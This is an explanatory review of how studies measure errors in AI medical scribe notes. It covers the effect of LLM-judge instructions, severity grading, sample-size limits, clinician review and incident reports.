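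Excluding errors in identities and dates also changes which product looks worst. Scribe C had errors in 42% of its notes and scribe B in 40%, but with those errors excluded the figures are 30% and 32%. These differences are too small to show that either product is better. Scribe A had the lowest rate both times, perhaps because it worked from transcripts and didn't have to recognise speech.

### Two clinicians check the panel

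Two clinicians checked samples of the panel's decisions without knowing what it had decided. The first, a physician and one of the study's authors, agreed that 20 of 21 upheld errors were genuine. In the exception, the scribe had stated when and why a patient stopped a medication, but the transcript marked that passage as uncertain. The second clinician, who had no other involvement in the study, accepted all 12 errors in the other sample. Because the samples were so small, the share of upheld errors that are genuine could be as low as about 77% by the first check and 76% by the second.

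Both clinicians also saw 13 alleged errors that the panel had rejected despite rating them highly important. They judged all 13 genuine as well, and graded 11 critical. In one case, the doctor had explained the warning signs of meningitis, including a rash that doesn't fade under pressure. The scribe recorded that the patient had such a rash, but the patient's rash did fade. Both AI reviewers had rejected this alleged error.

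The clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 accusations they saw, whether or not the panel had upheld them. The panel may have rejected many real errors, or clinicians may tend to accept an accusation when they see supporting evidence. Fox and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations because they included no accusations they knew to be false.

The physician was much less critical in another check, which asked whether each of ten omissions that the panel had rejected was a real omission that the study should have counted. The physician could judge eight and answered no for all eight. The change of question may have mattered, but so may the selection, since the panel had not rated all of these omissions as important. Most of the items also showed only part of the note.

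The two clinicians also differed on severity. When either disagreed with the AI's grade for an upheld error, the physician always graded it higher and the other clinician always graded it lower. No disagreement was larger than one step on a three-step scale.

### Changing only the instruction

To measure the effect of the instruction, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes again, which had 1,295 possible errors between them. They changed the instruction and kept the model, settings and transcripts the same.

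In the original review, the researchers told the model to be "a hard skeptic". It had to reject an accusation if it was unsure, or if the disputed text was a paraphrase, a normal documentation convention, a justified clinical inference or clinically unimportant. In the new review, they told it to judge like a colleague informally checking the note before sign-off. It had to uphold an accusation if a reasonable reviewer would want the text corrected, even if the point was minor or arguable.

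| Reviewer | Instruction | Possible errors upheld | Notes with an error | Errors per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Sceptical | 9.3% | 27.8% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | Sceptical | 17.8% | 54.8% | 2.0 |
| Full panel | Sceptical | 10.3% | 27.8% | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Sign-off | 79.0% | 96.5% | 8.9 |

The same notes could have a failure rate of 28% or 97%. Claude Opus 5 changed its verdict on 902 of the 1,295 possible errors, each time from rejected to upheld.

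The size of the effect partly reflects how the researchers collected the errors. Claude Opus 5 had proposed all of them and rated them at least moderately important, so it is not very surprising that it accepted four out of five once it was no longer told to refute them. The new instruction also changed several rules at once, including what to do when in doubt and whether minor errors count, so the experiment doesn't show which rule mattered most.

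The choice of model had a smaller but still large effect. Under the same sceptical instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. Adding GPT-5.5 and a tiebreaker to Claude's review barely changed the total, because the tiebreaker usually agreed with Claude. The researchers ran the panel only once, so it is unclear how much the count would vary if they repeated it with the same models and instructions.

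The instruction affects some error counts far more than others. In this sample, the panel upheld 4% of the claims that text was in the wrong section, while the sign-off review upheld 88%. A misplaced sentence is easy to defend because it is true, but most reviewers would still want to move it.

Across the whole audit, the panel upheld 32% of alleged errors in doses and other values and 25% of alleged inventions, both of which are easy to check against the transcript. It upheld only 6% of alleged omissions and fewer than 5% of alleged cases of the scribe recording a plan as done or a possibility as definite. Such errors can be dangerous, so a low count of them under a sceptical instruction is not reassuring.

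In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, the panel had rejected ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Ben Abacha and colleagues count a fact in the wrong section as missing from the right one, so a drug allergy mentioned only in the history would be an omission from the allergy list in their study but not in this one.

The instruction also changed how the products compared. Under the sceptical instruction, the share of possible errors that the panel upheld was 4.5 times as high for the worst product as for the best. Under the sign-off instruction, the ratio was only 1.2, and scribe B replaced scribe C as the worst. A fair comparison therefore requires the same reviewer for every product, but another reviewer might still rank the products differently.

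Fox and colleagues argue that differences in method could also explain why omissions range from 54% to 86% of errors in published audits. Their experiment supports this only in part. When two models judged the same possible errors, omissions made up 22% of those Claude Opus 5 upheld and 34% of those GPT-5.5 upheld, a gap of 12 percentage points compared with 32 across the published audits. Biro and colleagues found a gap of 29 points between two products that the same people reviewed, so differences between products probably matter as well.

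### Is a reasonable inference an error?

Inference is the hardest thing for any set of instructions to cover, because a good clinical note contains more than people said aloud. Augnito's study *Beyond Literal Summarization* tested two ways of handling it. A language model wrote SOAP notes for 100 anonymised consultations, and an AI judge checked every claim in them.

The researchers first told the judge to mark a claim as hallucinated if nobody had directly stated it. They then told it to accept paraphrases, equivalent drug names and any inference that a trained clinician would reasonably make. The average hallucination rate, presumably the share of claims flagged in each note, fell from 35.2% to 9.1%. These are some of the claims on which they compared the two versions:

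| Claim | What the transcript contains | Literal judge | Judge that accepts inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes lisinopril | The patient takes Zestril, a brand of lisinopril | Hallucinated | Supported |
| Peptic ulcer disease | Burning stomach pain, daily ibuprofen and a test for bacteria that cause ulcers | Hallucinated | Supported |
| Alert, in no acute distress | No such statement | Hallucinated | Supported |
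| Consider referral to a specialist if symptoms persist | No mention of a referral | Hallucinated | Supported |
| Allergic to sulfonamides | An allergy to penicillin only | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |

The literal judge was plainly wrong about lisinopril. Peptic ulcer disease is a fair guess, but the doctor only ordered tests and never named a diagnosis, while the note listed the ulcer without "possible" or "suspected". The referral is harder to defend. It is standard care for such patients, but the doctor didn't suggest it, and a colleague reading the note would think it was the doctor's plan. Under the study's own rules, the judge must reject a procedure or test that nobody mentioned, so accepting an unmentioned referral seems inconsistent.

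The sample note also contains precise details that aren't in the transcript. It gives the patient's age as 54, which may have come from his record, and his smoking history as 15 pack-years (packs smoked per day multiplied by years of smoking). The patient said only that he had smoked for about 15 years, so the figure is right only if he smoked a pack a day. The published comparison doesn't show how either judge treated these details.

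The Augnito researchers conclude that a judge that accepts inferences still flags real fabrications. Their published examples are weak evidence for this, because the two fabricated claims that both judges caught, a sulfonamide allergy and a family history of colorectal cancer, do not appear in the sample note.

Human annotators had an average rate of 10.4%, close to the second judge's 9.1%. This suggests that the literal rule was stricter than the annotators were, but they and the second judge may have flagged different claims despite the similar averages. The study doesn't report how many annotators there were, what instructions they had or how often they agreed with the judge.

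The instruction alone did not cause the fall. The second judge could also look up medical terms and drug names in a database, and it searched all four parts of the note's supporting facts instead of one. Augnito sells a scribe, so it has an interest in a standard that gives scribes a lower error rate. But part of its argument is convincing, since hardly any doctor would call "lisinopril" an error.

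Both sides of this dispute tend to overlook who made the inference. In the note that the senior clinician rechecked for Moramarco and colleagues, the consulting doctor had made it after talking to the patient, as a doctor is entitled to do. When a scribe makes the same inference, no clinician has yet judged whether it is sound, and the doctor may sign the note without noticing that it contains a new diagnosis.

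The distinction also has legal consequences. According to Fox and colleagues, Australia's regulator treats a scribe as a medical device if it produces a diagnosis or recommendation that the clinician didn't state. The referral in the Augnito study could meet that description, even though the study counts it as supported.

If the doctor in the invented cough consultation had stopped ramipril without explaining why, the draft's "Cough probably due to ramipril" would be an inference. A rater who accepted it would calculate a yield of 70%, and one who rejected it would calculate 60%. It is probably best to give inferences their own label, as Abridge does, so that readers can calculate the rate either way.

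### What clinicians find without help

Clinicians may report far fewer errors when nobody points them out. Bergman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, consistency, and clinical safety of AI-generated versus clinician-written clinical notes*, studied 385 simulated consultations from five countries. The researchers all have ties to the company whose scribe they tested. Fox and colleagues report that an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians working without it found errors in 6.2%.

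The clinicians may have missed errors or thought them too trivial to report, and the two percentages don't show which. Bergman and colleagues treat the percentages as limits on the true rate, which is more informative than publishing only the lower one. But the true rate could lie outside those limits if both methods missed the same errors or if the clinicians reported some that weren't real.

The low figure contrasts with the audit by Fox and colleagues, in which two clinicians confirmed nearly every error they were shown. A clinician who reads a whole note has to notice an error before judging it, whereas one who is shown the disputed sentence beside the transcript only has to judge it.

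However, clinicians don't always agree about errors that someone else has found. In *Are automated documentation-error judges fit to measure ambient AI scribes?* (2026), Bergman and colleagues asked ten clinicians whether alleged errors were genuine. Agreement was only 0.24 on a scale that, like kappa, corrects for chance. The near-unanimous acceptance in the audit may therefore reflect the two clinicians, or the errors they saw, more than how doctors generally judge scribes.

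### How much proof should an error require?

The words "strict" and "lenient" can be confusing here. Fox and colleagues call their sceptical instruction strict because an alleged error must survive an attempt to refute it, but this makes the review more lenient towards the scribe. The literal judge in the Augnito study was strict towards the scribe, because it rejected any claim that nobody had stated.

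Requiring strong proof of an error reduces false alarms, which waste clinicians' time. A reviewer who flags 97% of notes gives a doctor almost no help in deciding which ones need attention. A short list of errors, each with a quotation from the transcript, is also easier for a vendor or hospital to check. And if developers train AI scribes to satisfy a literal judge, the scribes may stop using medical terms and leave out diagnoses that the doctor would want.

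But serious errors can go uncounted under a demanding standard, as the meningitis case shows. Such a standard also works badly for errors that are hard to prove, such as a missing fact or a plan recorded with too much certainty. For a hospital deciding whether a product is safe to introduce, a missed error may do much more harm than a false alarm, which takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time.

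The right threshold for counting something as an error therefore depends on the purpose. A low threshold makes sense for finding problems before an AI scribe goes into use, especially with drugs, allergies and diagnoses, while a higher one makes more sense for warnings that interrupt a doctor at work. Neither 28% nor 97% is the true error rate, so published studies should ideally report results under both thresholds.

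### What a study needs to publish

Hospitals already have to ask for error rates. NHS England requires organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but according to Fox and colleagues it doesn't specify how to calculate one. They give the example of a vendor that reported capturing 90.2% of the relevant information but counted only major or critical gaps as missing. For a reader to compare one rate with another, a study should publish:

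- The full instructions, including how reviewers should treat doubtful cases, inferences, minor errors and facts in the wrong section.
- How reviewers found possible errors in the first place, and which ones they discarded before the final review. In the audit of three scribes, 7,780 possible errors never reached the panel, and nobody checked whether discarding them was right.
- What the rate is a percentage of, such as notes, sentences or facts, and whether an error found twice counts twice.
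- Which kinds of error reviewers did not look for. Fox and colleagues did not search specifically for stigmatising language, so their results don't show that it was absent.
- The number of reviewers and their professions or, for AI reviewers, the exact model and settings.
- How often reviewers agreed on the same notes, and whether they identified the same errors or only similar numbers of them.
- Where the consultations came from, and whether the scribe received audio, a transcript or the patient's record.
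- The error rate of notes by clinicians under the same review. Palm and colleagues found hallucinations in 20% of physicians' notes, which puts the 31% for AI notes in a different light.
- Any financial ties between the researchers and companies that sell scribes or evaluation tools.

This information lets readers see why two rates differ, but it doesn't remove the difference. To compare two products properly, reviewers have to use the same method on both, and preferably repeat the review with a second method. Cost is no longer a major obstacle. Fox and colleagues spent about $530 on AI models to find and review errors in 565 notes, and they have released their instructions and software. A smaller test is less precise. With their sample of 115 notes, the plausible range for the panel's error rate was 20.5% to 36.6%, too wide to separate two products whose true rates differ by ten percentage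 points.

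## What can these ratings show about patient safety?

An error in a draft harms a patient only if several other things go wrong as well. The clinician has to sign the note without correcting it, someone has to read the note later, and that person has to act on it. The swollen ankles that the scribe left out of the invented cough note could cause harm like this:

| Step | In the cough example | What measures it |
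|---|---|---|
| The scribe makes an error | The draft doesn't mention that amlodipine made the patient's ankles swell | Ratings of drafts |
| The error survives review | The doctor signs the note without noticing | Experiments with planted errors |
| Someone reads the note | A year later, another doctor looks up which drugs she has tried | Very little so far |
| Someone acts on it | The second doctor prescribes amlodipine, and her ankles swell again | Incident reports and, in principle, trials |

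The chain can break at any step. The first doctor may remember the ankle swelling while checking the draft, or the patient may speak up when the second doctor mentions amlodipine.

Ratings of drafts cover the first step. Yield covers only part of it, because it ignores omissions and treats a wrong dose like a harmless repetition. The rate of harm depends on all four steps:

share of notes that cause harm = share of drafts with a serious error × share of those errors missed at review × share of missed errors that someone relies on × share of those cases that end in harm

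A lower error rate doesn't guarantee less harm, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 5% of drafts contain a serious error, clinicians miss half of these errors, someone later relies on a fifth of the missed ones, and a tenth of those cases end in harm. One note in 2,000 would then harm a patient. If a better scribe made half as many serious errors, but clinicians trusted it so much that they missed all of them, just as many patients would come to harm.

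### How raters grade severity

Severity grades are an attempt to estimate the later steps without observing them. The grader judges what could happen if nobody corrects the error.

The largest study of this kind is by Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They tested 18 ways of producing notes, nearly all using GPT-4, on 25 consultations each. Most of the consultations came from the mock collection that Moramarco and colleagues used. Fifty doctors checked the resulting 450 notes, two per note. They looked for evidence in the transcript for each of the 12,999 note sentences, and marked any of the 49,590 transcript sentences that were clinically relevant but missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

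The doctors graded an error as "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected, and "minor" otherwise. They found hallucinations in 191 note sentences (1.47%) and graded 84 of them (44%) as major. They marked 1,712 transcript sentences (3.45%) as omitted and graded 286 of them (16.7%) as major.

Asgari and colleagues emphasise that an individual hallucination was much more likely than an individual omission to be major, but there were still more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. This ratio may be somewhat exaggerated, because a question and its answer can take up several transcript sentences but contain only one fact.

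The grade for an omission depends on the patient as well as the missing fact. One note left out that a patient with chest pain smoked two packs a day, and the reviewer called this major because smoking raises the risk of a heart attack. Another note left out that a patient with asthma did not smoke, which the reviewer called minor.

The researchers then rated the risk of the major errors with a method adapted from medical device safety. They combined how often an error appeared in the drafts with the worst harm it might do, which they rated from "minor" (such as a small injury that soon heals) to "catastrophic" (such as the death of several patients). The method doesn't estimate how often a doctor would miss the error or act on it.

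All seven authors worked for Tortus AI, and the study's first prompts came from the company's product. Two of the authors reviewed all the annotations and scored the possible harm. The grades may still be accurate, but the company has an interest in its errors looking minor.

The pooled rates also don't describe any one product, because they include set-ups that the company rejected and one set of notes that clinicians wrote themselves. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the AI notes but fewer omissions. This mixed result is better evidence than the comparison behind the paper's claim that its best set-ups made fewer errors than people do, because that comparison uses human error counts from a different study with different raters.

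### Why average harm can mislead

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) reported many more errors, most of them graded as harmless. GPT-4 wrote discharge summaries for 100 emergency visits at the University of California, San Francisco, using the emergency doctor's written note instead of a recording. Two emergency residents checked each summary and found hallucinations in 42% of the summaries, omissions in 47% and inaccuracies in 10%. GPT-4 is several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence about current products, but the grading is still useful.

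A senior emergency physician scored each error from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death). The mean score was 0.57. Three errors scored 4 or more, which means potential for permanent harm. The worst scored 6: a summary gave the diagnosis as vertigo, probably due to a stroke, when it was migraine. The other two errors were omissions of a stroke alert and an eye pressure measurement.

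A mean score is a poor measure of danger because trivial errors lower it. If GPT-4 had made another 100 errors that scored 0, the mean would have fallen by roughly half, but patients would have been no safer. A more useful finding is that up to three summaries in 100 contained an error that could have caused permanent harm.

The 42% figure would probably be lower in a real hospital. The researchers used notes from which software had removed identifying details, and sometimes medical ones too. GPT-4 filled these gaps with made-up information, which accounted for 15 of the 48 hallucinations, including the false stroke.

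The pilot at the University of California, Davis, where physicians graded errors in drafts from their own visits, offers a third comparison:

| Study | Who graded the errors | What counts as serious here | Serious hallucinations | Serious omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Two doctors per note, then senior clinicians | Could change diagnosis or treatment | 84 of 191 (44%) | 286 of 1,712 (17%) |
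| Taylor and colleagues (Davis) | The physician who saw the patient | 4 or 5 on a scale from 0 to 5 | 9 of 41 (22%) | 7 of 64 (11%) |
| Williams and colleagues | One emergency physician | 4 or more on a scale from 0 to 7 | 1 of 48 (2%) | 2 of at least 47 (4% or less) |

Much of the difference must come from the definitions, since an error can easily change a patient's treatment without being able to cause permanent harm. The studies also differ on which type of error is worse. Hallucinations had the lowest average harm score of the three types in the San Francisco study (0.42, compared with 0.67 for omissions), perhaps because many were guesses at removed text or routine advice to see another doctor.

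Grades can also be inconsistent within a study. The Davis physicians used their own judgement, and the scale covered risk to the physician and the health system as well as to the patient. A false statement that a patient was on methadone, an opioid, scored 3. Recording a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's scored 2, and a false statement that a patient had diabetes scored 4. Each grade may have made sense for that patient, but another physician could reasonably have ranked the three errors differently.

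### From a rate per sentence to a rate per note

A hallucination rate of 1.47% sounds low, but a doctor signs whole notes, not sentences. If errors were independent, so that one false sentence made another no more likely, the chance that a note of 28 sentences contained at least one hallucination would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0147)<sup>28</sup> ≈ 0.34

So about a third of notes would contain one. By the same calculation, major hallucinations alone, at 0.65% of sentences, would appear in about one note in six.

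In practice, errors cluster, which lowers both figures. If a scribe transcribes a drug name incorrectly, the wrong name may appear in the medication list, the assessment and the plan, producing three false sentences in one note. The 450 notes averaged 0.42 hallucinated sentences each. If every affected note had exactly two, 21% of notes would be affected, and if each had three, 14% would be.

Hallucinations were also concentrated in some set-ups. In one experiment, GPT-4 first turned the transcript into a list of facts and then wrote the note from the list. The 25 notes written this way, about a twentieth of all the notes, contained 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total. The estimated chance that a note contains at least one hallucination falls to 31% when it is calculated separately for these 25 notes and the other 425, still assuming independence within each group. Clustering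 within notes would lower it further, but Asgari and colleagues don't report how many notes contained a hallucination.

Clustering also affects how easily a doctor can find the errors. A doctor who sees a note with five hallucinations may become suspicious and check all of it, but may miss all five if each is in a different note. Studies should therefore report errors per note as well as per sentence.

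### Rare errors need large samples

Small studies can miss dangerous errors entirely. Suppose raters check 45 notes from one system, the number per system in Krishna and colleagues' study, and find no dangerous errors. The true rate could still be about 6.7%, because a sample of 45 notes from a system with that rate would contain no dangerous errors almost one time in twenty. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, puts the highest plausible rate of an event that never occurs in *n* cases at about 3 ÷ *n*.

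The rule also applies to Asgari and colleagues' best result. They reduced major omissions from 61 to none by revising their prompts over several experiments. But the last experiment had only 25 notes, so up to 12% of the notes from that set-up could still contain a major omission. Even that figure may be optimistic, because the researchers seem to have revised and tested the prompts on the same consultations, and the final prompt may suit those better than new ones.

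Finding a few serious errors doesn't give a precise rate either. In San Francisco, 3 of 100 summaries were dangerous, which is compatible with a true rate from 0.6% to 8.5%. At Davis, 19 of 356 drafts (5.3%) had an error that could have posed a serious risk, which is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 8%.

An error that occurs in one note in 1,000 is harder still to find. A sample of 356 drafts would have about a 70% chance of containing none. Yet the 31 physicians at Davis produced 7,545 notes in two months, so such an error would have occurred seven or eight times during the pilot. To show that the rate was no higher than one in 1,000, raters would have to check 3,000 notes without finding one.

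Comparing two products also takes many notes. Raters would need about 2,300 from each to have an 80% chance of telling a product with dangerous errors in 1% of its notes from one with 2%. Tortus AI paid its doctors £5 per note, so having two doctors check each note would cost £23,000 per product. A health service could afford that, but many doctors would refuse to check a note carefully for £5.

### Do clinicians catch the errors?

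Official guidance relies heavily on the second step of the chain. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of guidance on AI scribes, found that the main safeguard against AI errors is review by the clinician. One document tells clinicians to confirm that the captured information is "true, accurate, and complete". The analysis also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily.

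Researchers can measure how well clinicians check drafts by planting errors and counting how many remain after review. Biro and colleagues did this in 2025 in the experiment mentioned earlier, which used replies to patients' messages instead of clinical notes. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians received 18 messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The physicians could edit each reply before "sending" it.

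Most of the errors remained in the replies that physicians sent. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 physicians failed to address them adequately. This appears to be the range across the four errors, which would mean physicians missed 65% to 75% of them. Medical Economics reported that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75% of participants thought the drafts were safe.

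Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited, so a lack of edits doesn't prove that a draft was correct. They missed a larger share of the errors than that, which means that in roughly three cases out of ten they must have edited the reply but left the error in place. An edit is therefore weak evidence that someone has checked the draft properly.

The experiment's results may not carry over to clinical notes. A doctor who has just seen the patient should find it easier to spot a false statement than one who is answering a message. But notes are usually longer than messages, and serious errors in notes seem to be rarer than errors in the experiment, where more than a fifth of the drafts had them. People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare.

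Other evidence on review is more encouraging. In the Seoul study of discharge notes, five of six doctors removed an invented splint and dressing. In the speech-recognition study that O'Kane and colleagues cite, review cut clinically significant errors by nearly 90%. Speech-recognition errors may be easier to spot, since a misheard word often makes a sentence nonsensical, while a language model's errors usually read well.

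The estimate of harm depends heavily on how often physicians miss errors when they review drafts. If 5.3% of all 7,545 notes at Davis had a potentially serious error, about 400 drafts would have contained one. If physicians missed errors as often as in the message experiment, 260 to 300 of those errors would have entered patients' records. If review worked as well as it did for speech recognition, about 50 would have. An experiment that planted errors in the notes of doctors' own recent consultations would narrow this range more than another rating of drafts would.

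### What happens after the doctor signs

In a letter to *JMIR Medical Informatics*, Klang (2026) points out that people and software copy, summarise and code signed notes, and that AI tools may use them as input for new text. Small errors can therefore multiply, and Klang argues that researchers should measure safety at these later stages.

*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) is an early attempt to do so. The researchers added possible diagnoses that were meant to be unsupported to old hospital records, then had language models summarise the records. Some of the additions passed into the summaries, and standard measures of summary quality didn't detect them. A clinician who checked a sample found ten such cases. The summaries described all ten diagnoses as possible, not confirmed, but a doctor who reads such a summary might order tests for a disease that nobody had reason to suspect.

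This experiment is small and artificial. The hospital records date from before AI scribes, and the clinician judged only 14 of the 24 planted diagnoses to be unsupported. The experiment shows that errors can spread from one document to the next, but not how often this happens in practice.

### What live use has shown

Clinicians often notice errors in everyday use. In the survey *Ambient AI in primary care*, 141 British GPs were using a scribe, and 44% of them said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. About half (52%) considered the errors insignificant or minor. More than a third said errors were more common when several patients or carers were in the room, and about as many said they were more common when patients had complicated histories. The GPs could report only the errors they noticed, so the survey can't show how many they missed.

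Pilots often rely on the same kind of evidence. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study in Hawaii, assessed safety by asking clinicians to rate their own notes. The clinicians gave 86.6% of 494 notes one of the top two marks for accuracy and 12 notes the lowest. The scribe had produced more than 25,600 notes, so over 98% had no rating. The ratings also did not measure how severe errors were, so a note with a dangerous error could have received the same mark as a note with several harmless errors.

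Randomised trials would be the best way to find out whether scribes cause harm, but the existing ones mainly address other questions. In one trial, Lukac and colleagues compared two scribes with doctors' usual way of writing notes. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, reports that both scribes improved some measures of burnout but also produced clinically significant inaccuracies. Doctors reported these inaccuracies in a survey, so the result again depends on what they noticed and remembered. It shows that significant errors occur in real clinics but gives no reliable rate.

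Measuring harm directly would require a very large trial. If notes written without AI harm one patient in 2,000 and an AI scribe doubles that rate, researchers would need about 47,000 visits in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if some doctors are much more careful than others. They would also have to trace each injury back to a note.

A hospital study from September 2026 had a weaker design, comparing results before and after several sites introduced a scribe. Patient Safety Learning's *Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters* (2026) lists its outcomes as documentation time, note quality, and the experience of clinicians and patients, but not harm to patients. The scribe reduced the burden of documentation. Better notes may well make patients safer, but note quality is an indirect measure of safety.

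Complaints and incident reports come closest to the end of the chain. In August 2026, Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, warned that scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes four cases:

- A test result read "null demyelination", but the scribe dropped "null", and the patient heard that they had demyelination, a kind of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis.
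- A scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name.
- A summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication.
- A scribe recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned.

The first patient received a false and frightening diagnosis and believed it, so the error was not caught in review. On the harm scale that Asgari and colleagues used, this could be anything from "minor" to "considerable", depending on how badly the news affected the patient.

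Healthwatch found that patients are often the ones who notice the errors, so its cases are probably unrepresentative. A patient can recognise an unfamiliar drug in a letter, but may not see the full record or know that an important detail is missing. The cases also can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many notes they came from. The health service in England uses 27 scribes, so the cases may be of little use for judging any particular product.

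### Do health systems measure the wrong thing?

In *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors*, Yesil (2026) claims that health systems measure user satisfaction "while ignoring basic patient safety". The article is based on a *Lancet Digital Health* review of 52 studies published between 2023 and 2026, only four of which were randomised trials. Clinicians' satisfaction was consistently high, but few studies formally checked the notes' accuracy, and those that did found substantial error rates. Studies in real clinics almost never tracked errors systematically or graded harm.

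The review supports a narrower claim than Yesil's because it covers published research, and a hospital may check its notes without publishing the results. Other reviews also found little research on safety. Medical Economics (2026) reported that researchers at the University of Edinburgh screened 1,333 search results on how clinics introduce scribes and found only 13 empirical studies, with limited evidence about risks. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for research on AI summaries of medical text, cites an earlier review in which only one of 30 studies analysed risks to patient safety.

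The *Lancet Digital Health* review proposes a two-stage checklist called REDI-ADS. Developers would test a scribe and define the types of error they are counting before it goes into use. Health systems would then monitor its safety over the long term. Ratings of drafts suit the first stage. The second also requires some way of finding errors in signed notes, such as comparing a random sample with the recordings.

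### What ratings are good for

Unlike incident reports, ratings of drafts can reveal errors before a patient is harmed. For example, when Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 list the facts before writing the note, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47 compared with an earlier set-up. They rejected the change because of these ratings. Such comparisons are more reliable than the error rates themselves, provided that the same raters apply the same standard to both versions, since a different standard can change an error rate several times over.

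Ratings can also set an upper limit on harm. If 5% of drafts contain serious errors, those errors can harm patients through at most 5% of notes. The limit holds only if raters find all the serious errors, and it doesn't cover other ways a scribe might cause harm, such as when a doctor listens less carefully because the software is taking notes. Still, a health service could reasonably reject a product because the limit is too high, without waiting to find out how many errors reach patients.

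Ratings also show where errors tend to occur. In both GPT-4 studies, hallucinations were common in the plan, and in the San Francisco study, omissions were most common in the physical examination. In the audit of three commercial scribes, the largest group of errors was missing or wrong allergies and medications. Fox and colleagues argue that such findings show clinicians where to focus when they sign a note. A doctor with one minute to review a note would probably do better to check the medications, allergies and plan than to reread the description of symptoms.

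This advice is sensible but untested. A doctor who concentrates on the drug list may catch more wrong doses and fewer false diagnoses. Researchers could test this by planting errors throughout a set of notes, telling half of the doctors where errors are most common, and comparing which errors each group misses.
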